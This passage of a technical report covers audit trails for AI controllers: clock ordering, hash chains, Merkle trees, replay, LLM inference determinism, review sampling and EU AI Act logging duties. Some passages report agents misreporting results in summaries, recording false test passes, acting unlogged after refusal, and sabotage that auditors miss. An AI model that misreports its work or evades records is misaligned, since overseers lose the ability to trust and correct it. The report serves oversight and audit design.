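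The saving is large, but the conditions don't cover denials, so an agent could attempt a forbidden action, be refused and carry on without leaving a record. The third condition is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Fernandez argues that authority doesn't carry over from one moment to the next unless the software recomputes it from fresh data. A record from 17:20:00.0 therefore can't establish that the battery had permission at 17:20:00.1. To meet the condition, the software would need to keep the inputs of every action, which make up much of the record.

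The proposal includes definitions and proofs but no experiment. If the battery acts wrongly for 30 seconds without halting, a random one-in-a-hundred sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 300 bad actions. If it makes a single bad action, the chance is 1%. It is safer to keep every record for some months, or for as long as the law requires, and then take the sample.

### Clocks and the order of events

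Sequence numbers settle the order of events within one controller, but investigators usually have to rely on clocks to order events across machines, and getting the order wrong can lead them to the wrong cause. Suppose the line meter shows a jump in flow at 17:20:00.090, and a factory's recorder shows a large motor starting at 17:20:00.120. The motor seems to have started too late to cause the jump, but if the factory's clock is 50 milliseconds fast, the motor really started at 17:20:00.070, before the jump.

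If each clock can be wrong by up to a certain amount, the order of two events is certain only when their timestamps differ by more than twice that amount. With clocks accurate to within 1 millisecond, the timestamps must differ by more than 2 milliseconds.

Clocks need constant correction. A cheap clock that runs fast by ten parts in a million gains 100 microseconds in ten seconds and almost a second in a day. To correct it, a machine exchanges messages with a time server. Suppose the controller sends a request when its own clock reads 0 ms. The server's clock reads 13 ms when the request arrives and 14 ms when the reply leaves, and the controller's clock reads 7 ms when the reply arrives. The controller estimates how far it is behind the server as

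[(13 − 0) + (14 − 7)] / 2 = 10 ms

This estimate assumes that both messages took equally long, 3 milliseconds each. If the request took 5 milliseconds and the reply took 1, the true difference is 8 milliseconds and the estimate is off by 2. Averaging many exchanges doesn't remove this error if the request always takes the slower route. Networks whose equipment measures the delay at each step can synchronize clocks to within a microsecond. A correction can also set a clock back, giving a later record an earlier time, so every record needs its sequence number as well as a timestamp.

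A timestamp can be misleading even if the clock is perfect, because a reading may cover a period of time. Grid operators use phasor measurement units (PMUs) to measure the voltage and its phase at many places against a common clock. Each value comes from a short stretch of the wave, and the timestamp usually refers to the middle of that stretch. A sudden change can therefore appear in a reading timestamped slightly before the change happened.

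### The clock rule for high-frequency trading

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) sets a new clock rule for EU financial markets. Its clock provisions apply from 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. The limits, given in the *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), depend on trading speed. UTC is Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time.

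| Activity | Largest permitted difference from UTC | Timestamp precision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using high-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| Trading venues that process a message within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| Slower trading venues | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond or finer |
| Firms trading by voice | 1 second | 1 second or finer |

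According to A-Team Insight, fast venues previously had to keep their clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds and record timestamps to 1 microsecond. The new rule made the timestamps ten times finer but left the clock limit unchanged.

A timestamp with a precision of 0.1 microseconds may therefore be wrong by 100 microseconds. It is still useful for ordering events recorded by the same clock, because they share most of the clock's error. According to the rule, a venue may receive several thousand orders a second. But two firms can both comply while their clocks differ by 200 microseconds, and in the London Stock Exchange data described earlier, the average race between firms lasted 79 microseconds. The firms' own records therefore can't reliably show who acted first. The exchange can sort the orders by when they reached the same clock, but the firms may have sent them in a different sequence.

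The Commission also requires firms and venues to document how their clocks trace back to UTC and to review the system at least once a year. They must be able to identify the exact point at which the software or equipment applies a timestamp, and show that this point stays the same. This would be a good rule for the battery too, because a command's timestamp could refer to when the controller made the decision, when the message left the controller, or when it reached the inverter. If a software update switched the timestamp from one of these to another, the battery would appear to have become faster or slower.

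### What the Iberian inquiries could not reconstruct

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 tested recorders on a national scale. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists 355 MW of generation disconnecting in Granada at 12:32:57, 727 MW in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW in five provinces a second later. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had also disconnected. The invented battery would have acted about 240 times in those 24 seconds.

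The panel's 472-page final report appeared in March 2026. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not identify why some generating units had disconnected before the blackout, because fault recordings were missing or did not exist. The owners all told the panel that they had no such recordings. The article also quotes the panel as saying that many events happened so close together that their exact order is hard to establish, since "not all data is time-synchronised with sufficient accuracy". The panel's list of events may also be missing some disconnections.

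The grid operators in Portugal and France supplied their data on time, but collecting data from other companies in Spain was harder, according to the report's summary as quoted in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination and regulation*. The trade site Digital Substation reports that there were too few PMUs to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout.

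The Spanish government's own inquiry, completed in June 2025, met similar difficulties. Companies supplied information voluntarily and in varying detail. Some companies lacked the equipment to record what the inquiry needed, some measurements came from wrongly calibrated instruments, and some information had not arrived when the inquiry ended. The committee corrected the calibration errors and used extra checks and modelling to fill gaps. It considered the result a solid basis for its recommendations.

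These gaps limit the conclusions about individual power stations more than those about the blackout as a whole. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to several interacting factors, including weak voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting as the voltage rose. But Paul McArdle, who wrote the WattClarity article, wonders how complete the panel's diagram of causes can be. His doubt is reasonable, because a generator that disconnected for an unknown reason may have been responding to the high voltage or may have had a fault of its own.

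Cheap storage would not have solved all of this, because much of what the investigators lacked had never been recorded or had the wrong timestamp. The inquiry's cybersecurity group collected about 133 GB, roughly what the invented battery writes in five months. The length of a rolling buffer also matters. A ten-minute buffer saved at 12:33 would have started at 12:23, but ENTSO-E's briefing dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, two hours before the blackout. The Spanish inquiry asked for data from at least 09:00 and for information about the previous week. A full week of the battery's records takes about 6 GB.

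### Hash chains

An investigator who has all the records still needs to know whether someone changed them. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of data. The common SHA-256 function turns a record of any length into a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another record with the same hash.

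In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both its own contents and the previous hash:

Hₙ = hash(entryₙ, Hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the 17:20 entry from 6 MW to 5 MW, its hash no longer matches. If they replace that hash, the next one no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

The hash depends on the exact bytes, so "6" and "6.0" give different hashes. The software therefore needs one fixed way of writing each entry. It should also calculate the hash before compressing the entry, because otherwise a harmless later change of compression method would look like tampering.

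A hash chain alone doesn't stop a forger who controls the whole log. An ordinary computer can recalculate a day's hashes for the battery within seconds, and the altered log will then pass every check. Deleting the last hundred entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is still valid. To detect either change, someone outside the forger's control needs a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

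### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a chain can require a lot of data. The 17:20 command is number 624,000 of the day's 864,000 records. If an outside party holds the hash from midnight, an auditor needs the 240,000 records (240 MB) after 17:20 to connect the command to that hash, and can read all of them.

A Merkle tree makes this much more efficient. The software calculates a hash for each record, combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight records, an auditor who has record 3 and the root can check the record in these steps:

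1. Hash record 3, then combine the result with the hash of record 4 to get the hash for records 3 and 4.
2. Combine that with the hash for records 1 and 2 to get the hash for records 1 to 4.
3. Combine that with the hash for records 5 to 8, and compare the result with the root.

The auditor needs only three extra hashes because each step doubles the number of records covered. Nineteen doublings cover 524,288 records and twenty cover 1,048,576, so the auditor needs about 20 hashes to check one of the battery's 864,000 records. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes instead of 240 MB.

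The owner can also disclose one record without showing the others. This would be useful in an inquiry like Spain's, where the committee asked 67 participants for permission to publish details from their data and only one agreed. However, the proof includes the neighbouring record's hash, so if that record had few possible values, someone could work out its contents by hashing each possibility and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

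A tree also lets an owner delete some old records openly. The software can delete a record but keep its hash, so an auditor can still check the remaining records against the original root. The hashes for a day's 864,000 records take up less than 28 MB. The auditor can see how many records the owner deleted and where they were in the sequence, but not what they contained.

Someone can rewrite a record unnoticed until the next seal. If the battery's software seals its records every minute and sends each root outside, it sends 1,440 roots a day, or about 46 kB. Sealing every minute also helps prove that a forecast was made in advance. The forecast of stored energy at 17:30, written at 17:20, is sealed by 17:21, nine minutes before anyone can know the result. Sealing doesn't help prove this for the forecast of the next line reading, because the reading usually arrives before the next seal.

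### Keys, custody and receipts

A digital signature shows whose key signed a log. The controller signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the private key is stored on the same disk as the log, an intruder can change a record and sign it again. A security chip can keep the key hidden and produce signatures on request. An intruder who takes over the controller can still request signatures for false records, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

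Another protection limits the damage an intruder can do to past records. Each minute, the software uses a secret key to calculate an authentication code for its entries, replaces the key with the key's hash, and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at 17:20 finds only the current key and can't work back to the one used at 17:00. An outside party that holds the day's first key can derive all the later ones and check every code. Because that party could also forge the codes, the owner still needs a separate signature in case they disagree about the records.

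Someone whose interests differ from the owner's should hold the roots. The grid company is a natural choice for the battery, and the insurer could hold another copy. They should compare roots occasionally, because the owner could maintain two versions of the log and give each party the root of a different one. If the owner deletes or loses the records, the grid company can use the roots to prove that they existed but can't restore them, so it should also hold a copy of the records, encrypted if they are confidential. The archive should include the public keys too, or nobody will be able to check the signatures in ten years.

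Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would use these tools to create signed receipts for AI agents' actions. When an agent sends a payment, for example, its software would produce a short signed statement identifying the agent, the action, the time and the rule that allowed it. The statement can also include hashes of the inputs and of the previous receipt, which would link the receipts in a chain. The recipient can check the signature without access to the agent's internal logs. Fernandez's list of audit fields doesn't include a signature, but it could supply much of the receipt's content. It covers the final decision, the variables on which the agent's authority depended, why each one mattered and how uncertain it was.

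A receipt's value as evidence depends on who signs it. If the agent's operator signs, the receipt proves only that the operator made the statement, which it can't easily deny later. A bank's signature on the payment it received is better evidence that the instruction arrived. For the battery, the inverter could sign its acknowledgement of the 6 MW command. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, so signing ten acknowledgements a second would add about 55 MB a day. A small processor in an inverter may be too slow for this, in which case it could sign one root for each minute's acknowledgements.

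### What a valid seal leaves open

Hashes and signatures can show that a record hasn't changed since it was sealed, but not that it was true when the software wrote it. If the line meter reads 0.2 MW too high, the log preserves the wrong reading. If a language model invents a reason for an action, the signature proves only which key signed that reason. Finding such errors requires comparing the record with other evidence.

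A seal also can't show that the log is complete. A gap in the sequence numbers shows that an entry is missing, but only if the controller assigned that entry a number. If a technician sets the battery to 3 MW from the inverter's own control panel at 17:25, the controller's log has no gap and every hash matches, because the controller didn't issue the command. An investigator would have to find the command in the inverter's own log, or notice that the battery meter shows 3 MW while the controller's records show 6 MW.

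## Checking whether the records are true

Suppose the sealed record of the 6 MW command gives high evening prices as the reason. The record has no blank fields, its hash is valid, and recomputing the command from the stored inputs gives 6 MW. The error in the stated reason appears only when someone removes the line limit, recomputes, and gets 2 MW. If the record instead contains a reading from a faulty line meter, recomputing can't reveal the error, so the checker needs a second meter.

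### Completeness

The weakest check is whether the records exist and are complete. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes measures for this and tests them on a simulated warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second. Its framework, TRACE, is different from Chang and Chang's record format of the same name.

Temporal continuity measures how much of a period the log covers:

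TC = 1 − (total length of gaps) / (length of the period)

If the battery's log fails for 36 seconds in an hour, TC is 1 − 36/3,600, or 99%. The score is the same whether the log lost 360 records in a row during an overload or 360 single records scattered through a quiet hour. An auditor therefore also has to look at where the gaps are.

Decision reconstructability is meant to measure whether an independent engineer can find out what the robot did, what else it considered and why it chose as it did:

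DR = 1[action in log] × 1[alternatives in log] × 1[rationale in log]

Each factor is 1 if the item is in the log and 0 if it isn't, so the formula tests only whether the fields are present. A battery record with the action "6 MW", the alternative "2 MW" and the rationale "evening prices were high" gets the maximum score.

Temel reports a DR of 98.1%, but also reports that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, which would make the DR 95.4%. The 98.1% matches the average of the scores for five scenarios of 100 decisions each, but one of those scores is 96.6%, which a yes-or-no measure can't produce from 100 decisions. The score mainly reflects how Temel set up the simulation, which cut off the rationale 2% of the time and, 2.5% of the time, failed to generate the conditions under which the robot would have chosen differently.

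A log can include every action and still contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The paper therefore scores coverage (whether the action appears at all) separately from fidelity (whether enough fields are kept to reconstruct it). *Brain API* (2026) tests fidelity with six questions that an auditor might ask, such as what else the system considered. An auditor could answer all six from the paper's own record format, but only two from an ordinary log of approvals and refusals. The comparison somewhat favours the new format, because two of the questions concern alternatives that an ordinary approval system never receives.

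An agent's summary of its own work can't replace a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared summaries with logs in 5,115 sessions and found that the average summary mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Any short summary will omit most actions, so this figure alone isn't a serious fault. The more serious problem is that about a third of the claims in the summaries were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", and these are the hardest to confirm from a log of actions.

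### Replay

Replay recomputes an action from its stored inputs and software version and compares the result with the stored command. How much a match proves depends on where the recomputation starts. *Faramesh* (2026) defines replay as repeating the authorisation decision from the record alone, which excludes the agent's reasoning. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a replay of this kind for 7,500 harmless agent actions, all of which matched. Like the strict audit trail described earlier, a match doesn't show where the proposal came from.

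A fuller replay starts from the sensor readings, runs the neural network again and recomputes every later step. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (You, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports such a replay for a simulated robot that injects beneath the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye.

### The retinal-injection study

The needle's permitted movements change as the procedure advances.

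| Phase | Permitted movement | Limits per step |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming, outside the eye | Any direction, and tilting | One unit of output is 500 micrometres or 2° |
| Guarded entry | Forward only, along a locked line | At least a set minimum, at most 500 micrometres |
| Insertion | Forward only, along the same line | At most 150 micrometres, and none in the last 35 |

The controller receives 48 numbers describing the needle, the target and the state of the procedure. It turns them into a command in four steps:

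1. **Proposal.** The neural network has a separate output section for each phase. Each section proposes five numbers, and only the proposal for the current phase goes forward. The task software determines the phase, so the network can't choose it.
2. **Regulator.** A second learned component adjusts the forward motion when less than 100 micrometres remain.
3. **Action contract.** Fixed rules set forbidden movements to zero and bring the rest within their limits.
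4. **Decoder.** A fixed formula converts the result into a physical movement and stops all forward motion in the last 35 micrometres.

Each trace entry stores the observation before and after scaling, the phase, the proposals from all three sections, and which one the controller used. It also stores the proposal after the regulator, the action after the contract, the final command, the next phase, and the settings and limits in force. Writing the entry doesn't affect the command.

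A record that credited the controller's results to the network alone would be badly wrong, because the fixed steps matter a great deal to performance. In the main trials, the full controller completed 94.27% of procedures and finished within 35 micrometres of the target in 64.40%. When You and colleagues added the contract and decoder to a simpler network without retraining it, the share of procedures completed rose from 12.27% to 90.47%.

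For the audit, the researchers ran 500 new procedures and logged 96,350 commands. A separate program recomputed each command from the stored observation, phase, settings and network weights. It used the stored intermediate values only for comparison, not as inputs to the next step, so they couldn't hide an earlier error. Every recomputed command matched the logged one exactly.

They then recomputed selected commands with one rule switched off and everything else unchanged. The command moved in the predicted direction in all 1,996 cases where the rule had been restricting it, and stayed the same in another 3,139 cases where the rule was inactive or irrelevant. The measured changes varied greatly in size. The first four in this table are on the controller's internal scale.

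| Rule switched off | Change in the command |
|---|---|
| Regulator near the target | Forward motion up by 0.00328 |
| Maximum during insertion | Forward motion up by 0.27944 |
| Minimum during guarded entry | Forward motion down by 0.69735 |
| Ban on sideways motion and tilting | Those motions change by 0.00993 |
| Stop in the last 35 micrometres | Forward motion up by 0.341 micrometres |

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because removing a maximum that is holding a command down can only raise the command. The test is useful for finding rules that are written down but not enforced. Knight Capital's $2 million account limit would have failed it, because switching off the limit would have changed nothing, even when the account was thousands of times over it. The battery example described earlier used the same kind of test, removing the limits one at a time and solving the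 problem again.

The last experiment shows why the trace needs the intermediate steps. The researchers planted 2,496 faults, each breaking one rule of the trace, and tried to identify the broken rule. They never identified it from the outcome of the procedure. They identified it in 44.2% of cases from the final action and in all cases from the full trace.

These results come from a deterministic simulator with no tissue, force, sensor error or robot dynamics. The researchers planted only the kinds of faults that the trace was designed to expose, so real software faults may be harder to find. They also state that the audit doesn't explain why the network made its proposals or establish clinical safety. If a sensor had reported the needle 50 micrometres from its true position, replay would still have matched perfectly. A correct command also doesn't guarantee a correct movement. When the researchers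 calculated how five robot arms would follow the successful paths, one arm could complete only 87% of them.

### Unrecorded inputs and changed software

Replay fails if the original calculation used something that the record lacks. Common omissions are a price fetched from an outside service, a random number, and the controller's memory of earlier steps. The order in which messages arrived is easier to overlook.

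In *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how message order varies between runs in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. They ran a test version of a self-driving system 20 times with the same workload. Its route planner receives messages from six other components. For 12 of the 15 possible pairs of these messages, how often one arrived before the other changed by more than ten percentage points between runs, and for three pairs the usual order reversed. The planner could therefore work from different information in each run.

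The result can also depend on the processor. *RSLCPP* (2026) reports that a program estimating a vehicle's movement from laser scans gave fully repeatable results under ROS 2 on one processor, but its results varied noticeably on two others. A framework that controls the order of execution gave identical results in all 600 runs of a separate test.

Teper and colleagues' solution gives every message a logical time and processes messages in that order, whenever they physically arrive, so the order is the same in every run. The average delay from laser scan to steering command rose to 101 milliseconds in every run, from between 3 and 87 before, but the worst delay after start-up was about 102 milliseconds either way. For the battery, 101 milliseconds is a whole control cycle. If the owner needs repeatability only for audits, the controller can avoid the added delay by processing messages as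 they arrive and logging the order in which it used them.

Changed software is a simpler problem, but archives often fail to prevent it. A version number doesn't help if nobody can still run that version. The archive needs the program, the network's weights, the settings and the supporting libraries, with a hash of each in the record. Rerunning the software may also require the same type of processor, because a neural network's arithmetic can give slightly different results on different processors.

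### Arithmetic that doesn't repeat

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A language model performs billions of such additions. A server usually handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch affect how the processor groups its sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of non-repeatable output. The differences are tiny, but if two candidate words are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and all the later text can change as a result.

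Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that ordinary batching produced the same text in only 52.59% of comparisons when the other requests in the batch changed. Most changes in wording don't matter to a controller, but two of the 188 requests that asked a model to call a software function produced a different call, which could mean a different action if the agent has access to equipment. On one type of processor, the output varied even when the model handled one request at a time, until the researchers disabled one software component.

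Several recent methods fix this. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab released routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the routines produced identical output 1,000 times in a row, with an overhead of about 61.5%, which later engineering reduced to about 34%. The routines can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request that needed repeatable output reduced the whole batch's speed by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) measured an overhead of up to 36.2 times for a single operation, matrix multiplication. Both papers propose alternatives.

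| Method | How it works | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-order routines | Add in the same order for every batch size | About 34% after later engineering |
| LLM-42 | Runs fast, checks the output, and redoes it if it differs | Roughly proportional to the share of requests that need it |
| CoRun | Reads each prompt separately, then uses batches of one fixed shape | About three times the delay, in tests by Qi and colleagues |
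| BlockLock | Fixes the shape and position of the protected request | 0.5–0.8% more delay |

The overhead figures in the table come from different models, processors and comparisons, so they are only a rough guide. BlockLock's overhead is very low, but its output repeats only while the hardware, software versions, numerical precision and batch size stay the same. An auditor checking a record years later would therefore need a matching machine, but could fill the rest of the batch with any text. *Vosti* (2026) instead proves in advance, under stated assumptions, that the software gives repeatable output.

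The battery's small network can run on its own processor, which avoids the batching problem. If exact replay still isn't possible, the record should include the network's raw output. An auditor can then exactly replay the fixed steps that follow the network, and run the network several times to see whether the stored output is typical.

### Comparing many records

Some false records look correct individually. The auditor can start by checking whether the 95% forecast intervals are calibrated. If they are, a random sample of 1,000 records will usually have between 37 and 63 results outside their intervals, so a count of 80 would mean the intervals are too narrow. The sample must cover the whole period, not a single calm spell.

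Independent meters can check the measured results. The battery's recorded output should equal the load minus the line flow, but as calculated earlier, this comparison is uncertain by about 0.3 MW. Changes in output can be compared more precisely than levels. When the battery goes from 0 to 6 MW, the line flow should fall by 6 MW, and a meter that reads 0.5% too high is wrong by only 0.03 MW on that change. Averaging over a hundred such changes removes most of the effect of random movements in the load. It would then be easy to detect a battery that delivered 5.5 MW when its records showed 6 MW.

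The meters must be independent. In an experiment in *Hearsay* (2026), a planted program told an AI coding agent that a failed test had passed, and the agent's record contained the same false result, so agreement between the agent and its record did not show that the result was true. The experimenters got independent evidence from the operating system's log of what the programs had done.

Formal rules over time can test whole sequences of records. Signal temporal logic is a language for writing such rules, mostly with the operators "always" and "eventually". *FixDrive* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a vehicle's speed must always be below 60. A rule for the battery could require the line to return to 40 MW or less within one second whenever it exceeds 40 MW. The 40.6 MW reading doesn't break this rule if the next command corrects it. The line does break the rule once the battery's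 stored-energy and line limits conflict, because it then stays overloaded.

Software can also calculate how close a vehicle came to breaking a rule. If the speed limit was 60 and the vehicle's top speed was 58, the margin was 2. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes a different score, which adds up the weights of the broken rules. A drive that breaks a collision rule with weight 8 and a clearance rule with weight 1 scores 9. This score accounts for how important each broken rule is, but not how severely it was broken.

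*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind that ran on 20 automated vehicles at a competition in China. The main problems it found were that vehicles misunderstood right of way and violated road markings. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, but if they examined only the violations it reported, any it missed would still be unknown.

### How many records to sample

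Software can check hashes, replay commands and test formal rules for every record. Judging whether a reason makes sense takes a person, who can read only a sample. If a fraction p of all records is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen records contain no fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are faulty, the chance of finding no fault in 300 random records is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. When an auditor finds no faults, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of records checked. If the auditor finds one fault in the 300 records, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

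A bound of 1% still allows 8,640 faulty battery records a day. If the real rate is one in 10,000, or about 86 a day, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing no faulty records. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to sample about 30,000 records. At ten seconds each, 300 records take 50 minutes to read and 30,000 take 83 hours.

Targeted sampling can reduce this work. If all 86 faults are among the roughly 43,200 readings a day that fall outside their intervals, about one in 500 of those records is faulty, and a sample of about 1,500 is enough. But this sample would reveal nothing about the other 95% of records, so the auditor should also draw a smaller random sample from them. Other good targets are records in which a safety filter changed the proposal, a fallback took over, or a limit had no margin left.

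The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list. *Hearsay* reports that its first count of misleading records used an outdated index, which omitted ten runs and included seven superseded ones. That count found two misleading records, but the corrected list has four. The auditor should also choose the sample after the owner has sealed the records, so that nobody can alter the chosen ones.

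The same arithmetic applies to published results. *Brain API* reports that decisions could be verified from the record alone in 10 of 10 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, this would rule out only failure rates above 26%. The 96,350 exact replays in the retinal study would lower that limit to about 0.003% if they were independent, but they came from 500 procedures. If faults affected whole procedures, the limit would be 0.6%.

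### Who should check

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions. It says developers should build the logging, organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep their audit trails consistent.

The battery's owner can run the automatic checks every day, but benefits when they pass. The grid company is well placed to repeat them because it would hold the hashes and a copy of the records, has its own line meter, and would suffer from an overload. The controller's engineers know best what each rule should do, so they should write down the expected effect of switching that rule off, and someone else should run the test. If the network's weights are confidential, an independent engineer can run the replay on the owner's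 premises.

People are much less reliable at judging explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants judged an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

| What participants saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
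|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the differences on wrong answers are too small to be sure. Each percentage in that column is based on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points. It is clearer that every group did poorly, since overall accuracy ranged from 54% to 60% and guessing would give 50%.

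The participants' ratings were a poor guide to what helped. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of responses and the model's actual reasoning in 56.5%, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. Participants who said they already knew the answer were right 62–80% of the time, compared with 47–59% for those who couldn't solve the problem. This suggests reviewers need a way to work out the answer themselves more than they need a better explanation. A reviewer of the battery's records should be able to change the line limit and see the resulting command.

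Engineers reviewing control records might do better than these participants, who were high-school graduates judging whether answers were right, not whether explanations were faithful. But in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), which used longer logs, human auditors did only slightly better than chance.

An owner can measure how often its reviewers catch false explanations by planting some in copies of records. If a reviewer finds 30 of 40, they probably also miss about a quarter of real faults, and they have to read 400 records instead of 300 to support the same 1% bound. The planted explanations should be plausible, such as "evening prices were high", because reviewers will easily spot absurd ones.

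## What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act will require providers and users of some infrastructure controllers to keep logs, but its logging article does not require those logs to include the reason for an action, the limit that permitted it or the expected outcome. Rules for trading, vehicles and power grids are more specific, though each covers only part of the battery's record.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

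*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also help the provider (the company that develops and sells the system) monitor it after the sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

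Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific log contents only for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Such software must record when each use started and ended, which database it searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the results. The article sets no such minimum for a battery controller. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) explains how Article 12 relates to three other articles.

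| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging |
| 13 | Provider | Explain how deployers can collect and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can change the minimum. Six months of the battery's records take up about 158 GB. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Under Article 21, an authority can demand the logs from the provider if it gives its reasons, but none of these articles lets the public see them.

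Article 12 doesn't mention tampering. An unsealed battery log can still have value as evidence, because the grid company's own meter could confirm much of it. The Help Net Security article, whose author is building a tool that signs AI agents' logs, therefore goes too far in arguing that logs have no value as evidence if someone could have altered them unnoticed. The author also expects any system that signs and chains every action to satisfy the intention of Article 12, but it wouldn't if the signed entries omitted the events that Article 12's three purposes call for.

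The duties have not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026 without changing their substance. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to a learned controller in a surgical tool.

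### When an infrastructure controller is high-risk

The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A trained neural network that controls a battery fits this definition. The optimiser described earlier may not, because European Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude some systems that only carry out established mathematical optimisation. The Act could therefore require logs for the neural network, whose decisions are hard to explain, but not for the optimiser. Anyone with the optimiser's inputs can recompute the reasons for its decisions.

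Annex III covers AI that the provider intends as a safety component in certain kinds of infrastructure. The law firm Steptoe lists these as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a safety component protects the infrastructure or people, but the infrastructure can function without it. The recital's examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A battery controller that only buys and sells electricity would probably not qualify. One that keeps a power line from overloading plausibly would, because an overload can damage the line.

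The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that advertises overload prevention can hardly claim later that the controller has no safety role. An owner who buys a controller for price trading and then uses it to protect the line may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that don't materially influence decisions. Help Net Security considers this exemption hard to claim for an agent that acts on its own. It would be even harder to claim for a controller that sends commands straight to an inverter.

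### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but not those based on critical infrastructure systems, which fall under point 2 of Annex III. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of any other Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

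Suppose the battery delivers 5 MW when the line needs 6 MW, and a street loses power. The residents can't use Article 86 to find out why. But the exception to Article 86 doesn't cancel the duty to keep logs, so an authority could still obtain the logs.

EU data protection law is unlikely to help the residents either, because its right to an explanation covers automated decisions about individuals that use their personal data, and a district's total load isn't personal data. AlgoSoc argues that this right takes precedence over Article 86 wherever both could apply.

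### How the European draft standard defines traceability

Two draft standards fill in some of what Article 12 leaves open. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, write the technical specification, and the European bodies connect it to the AI Act. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

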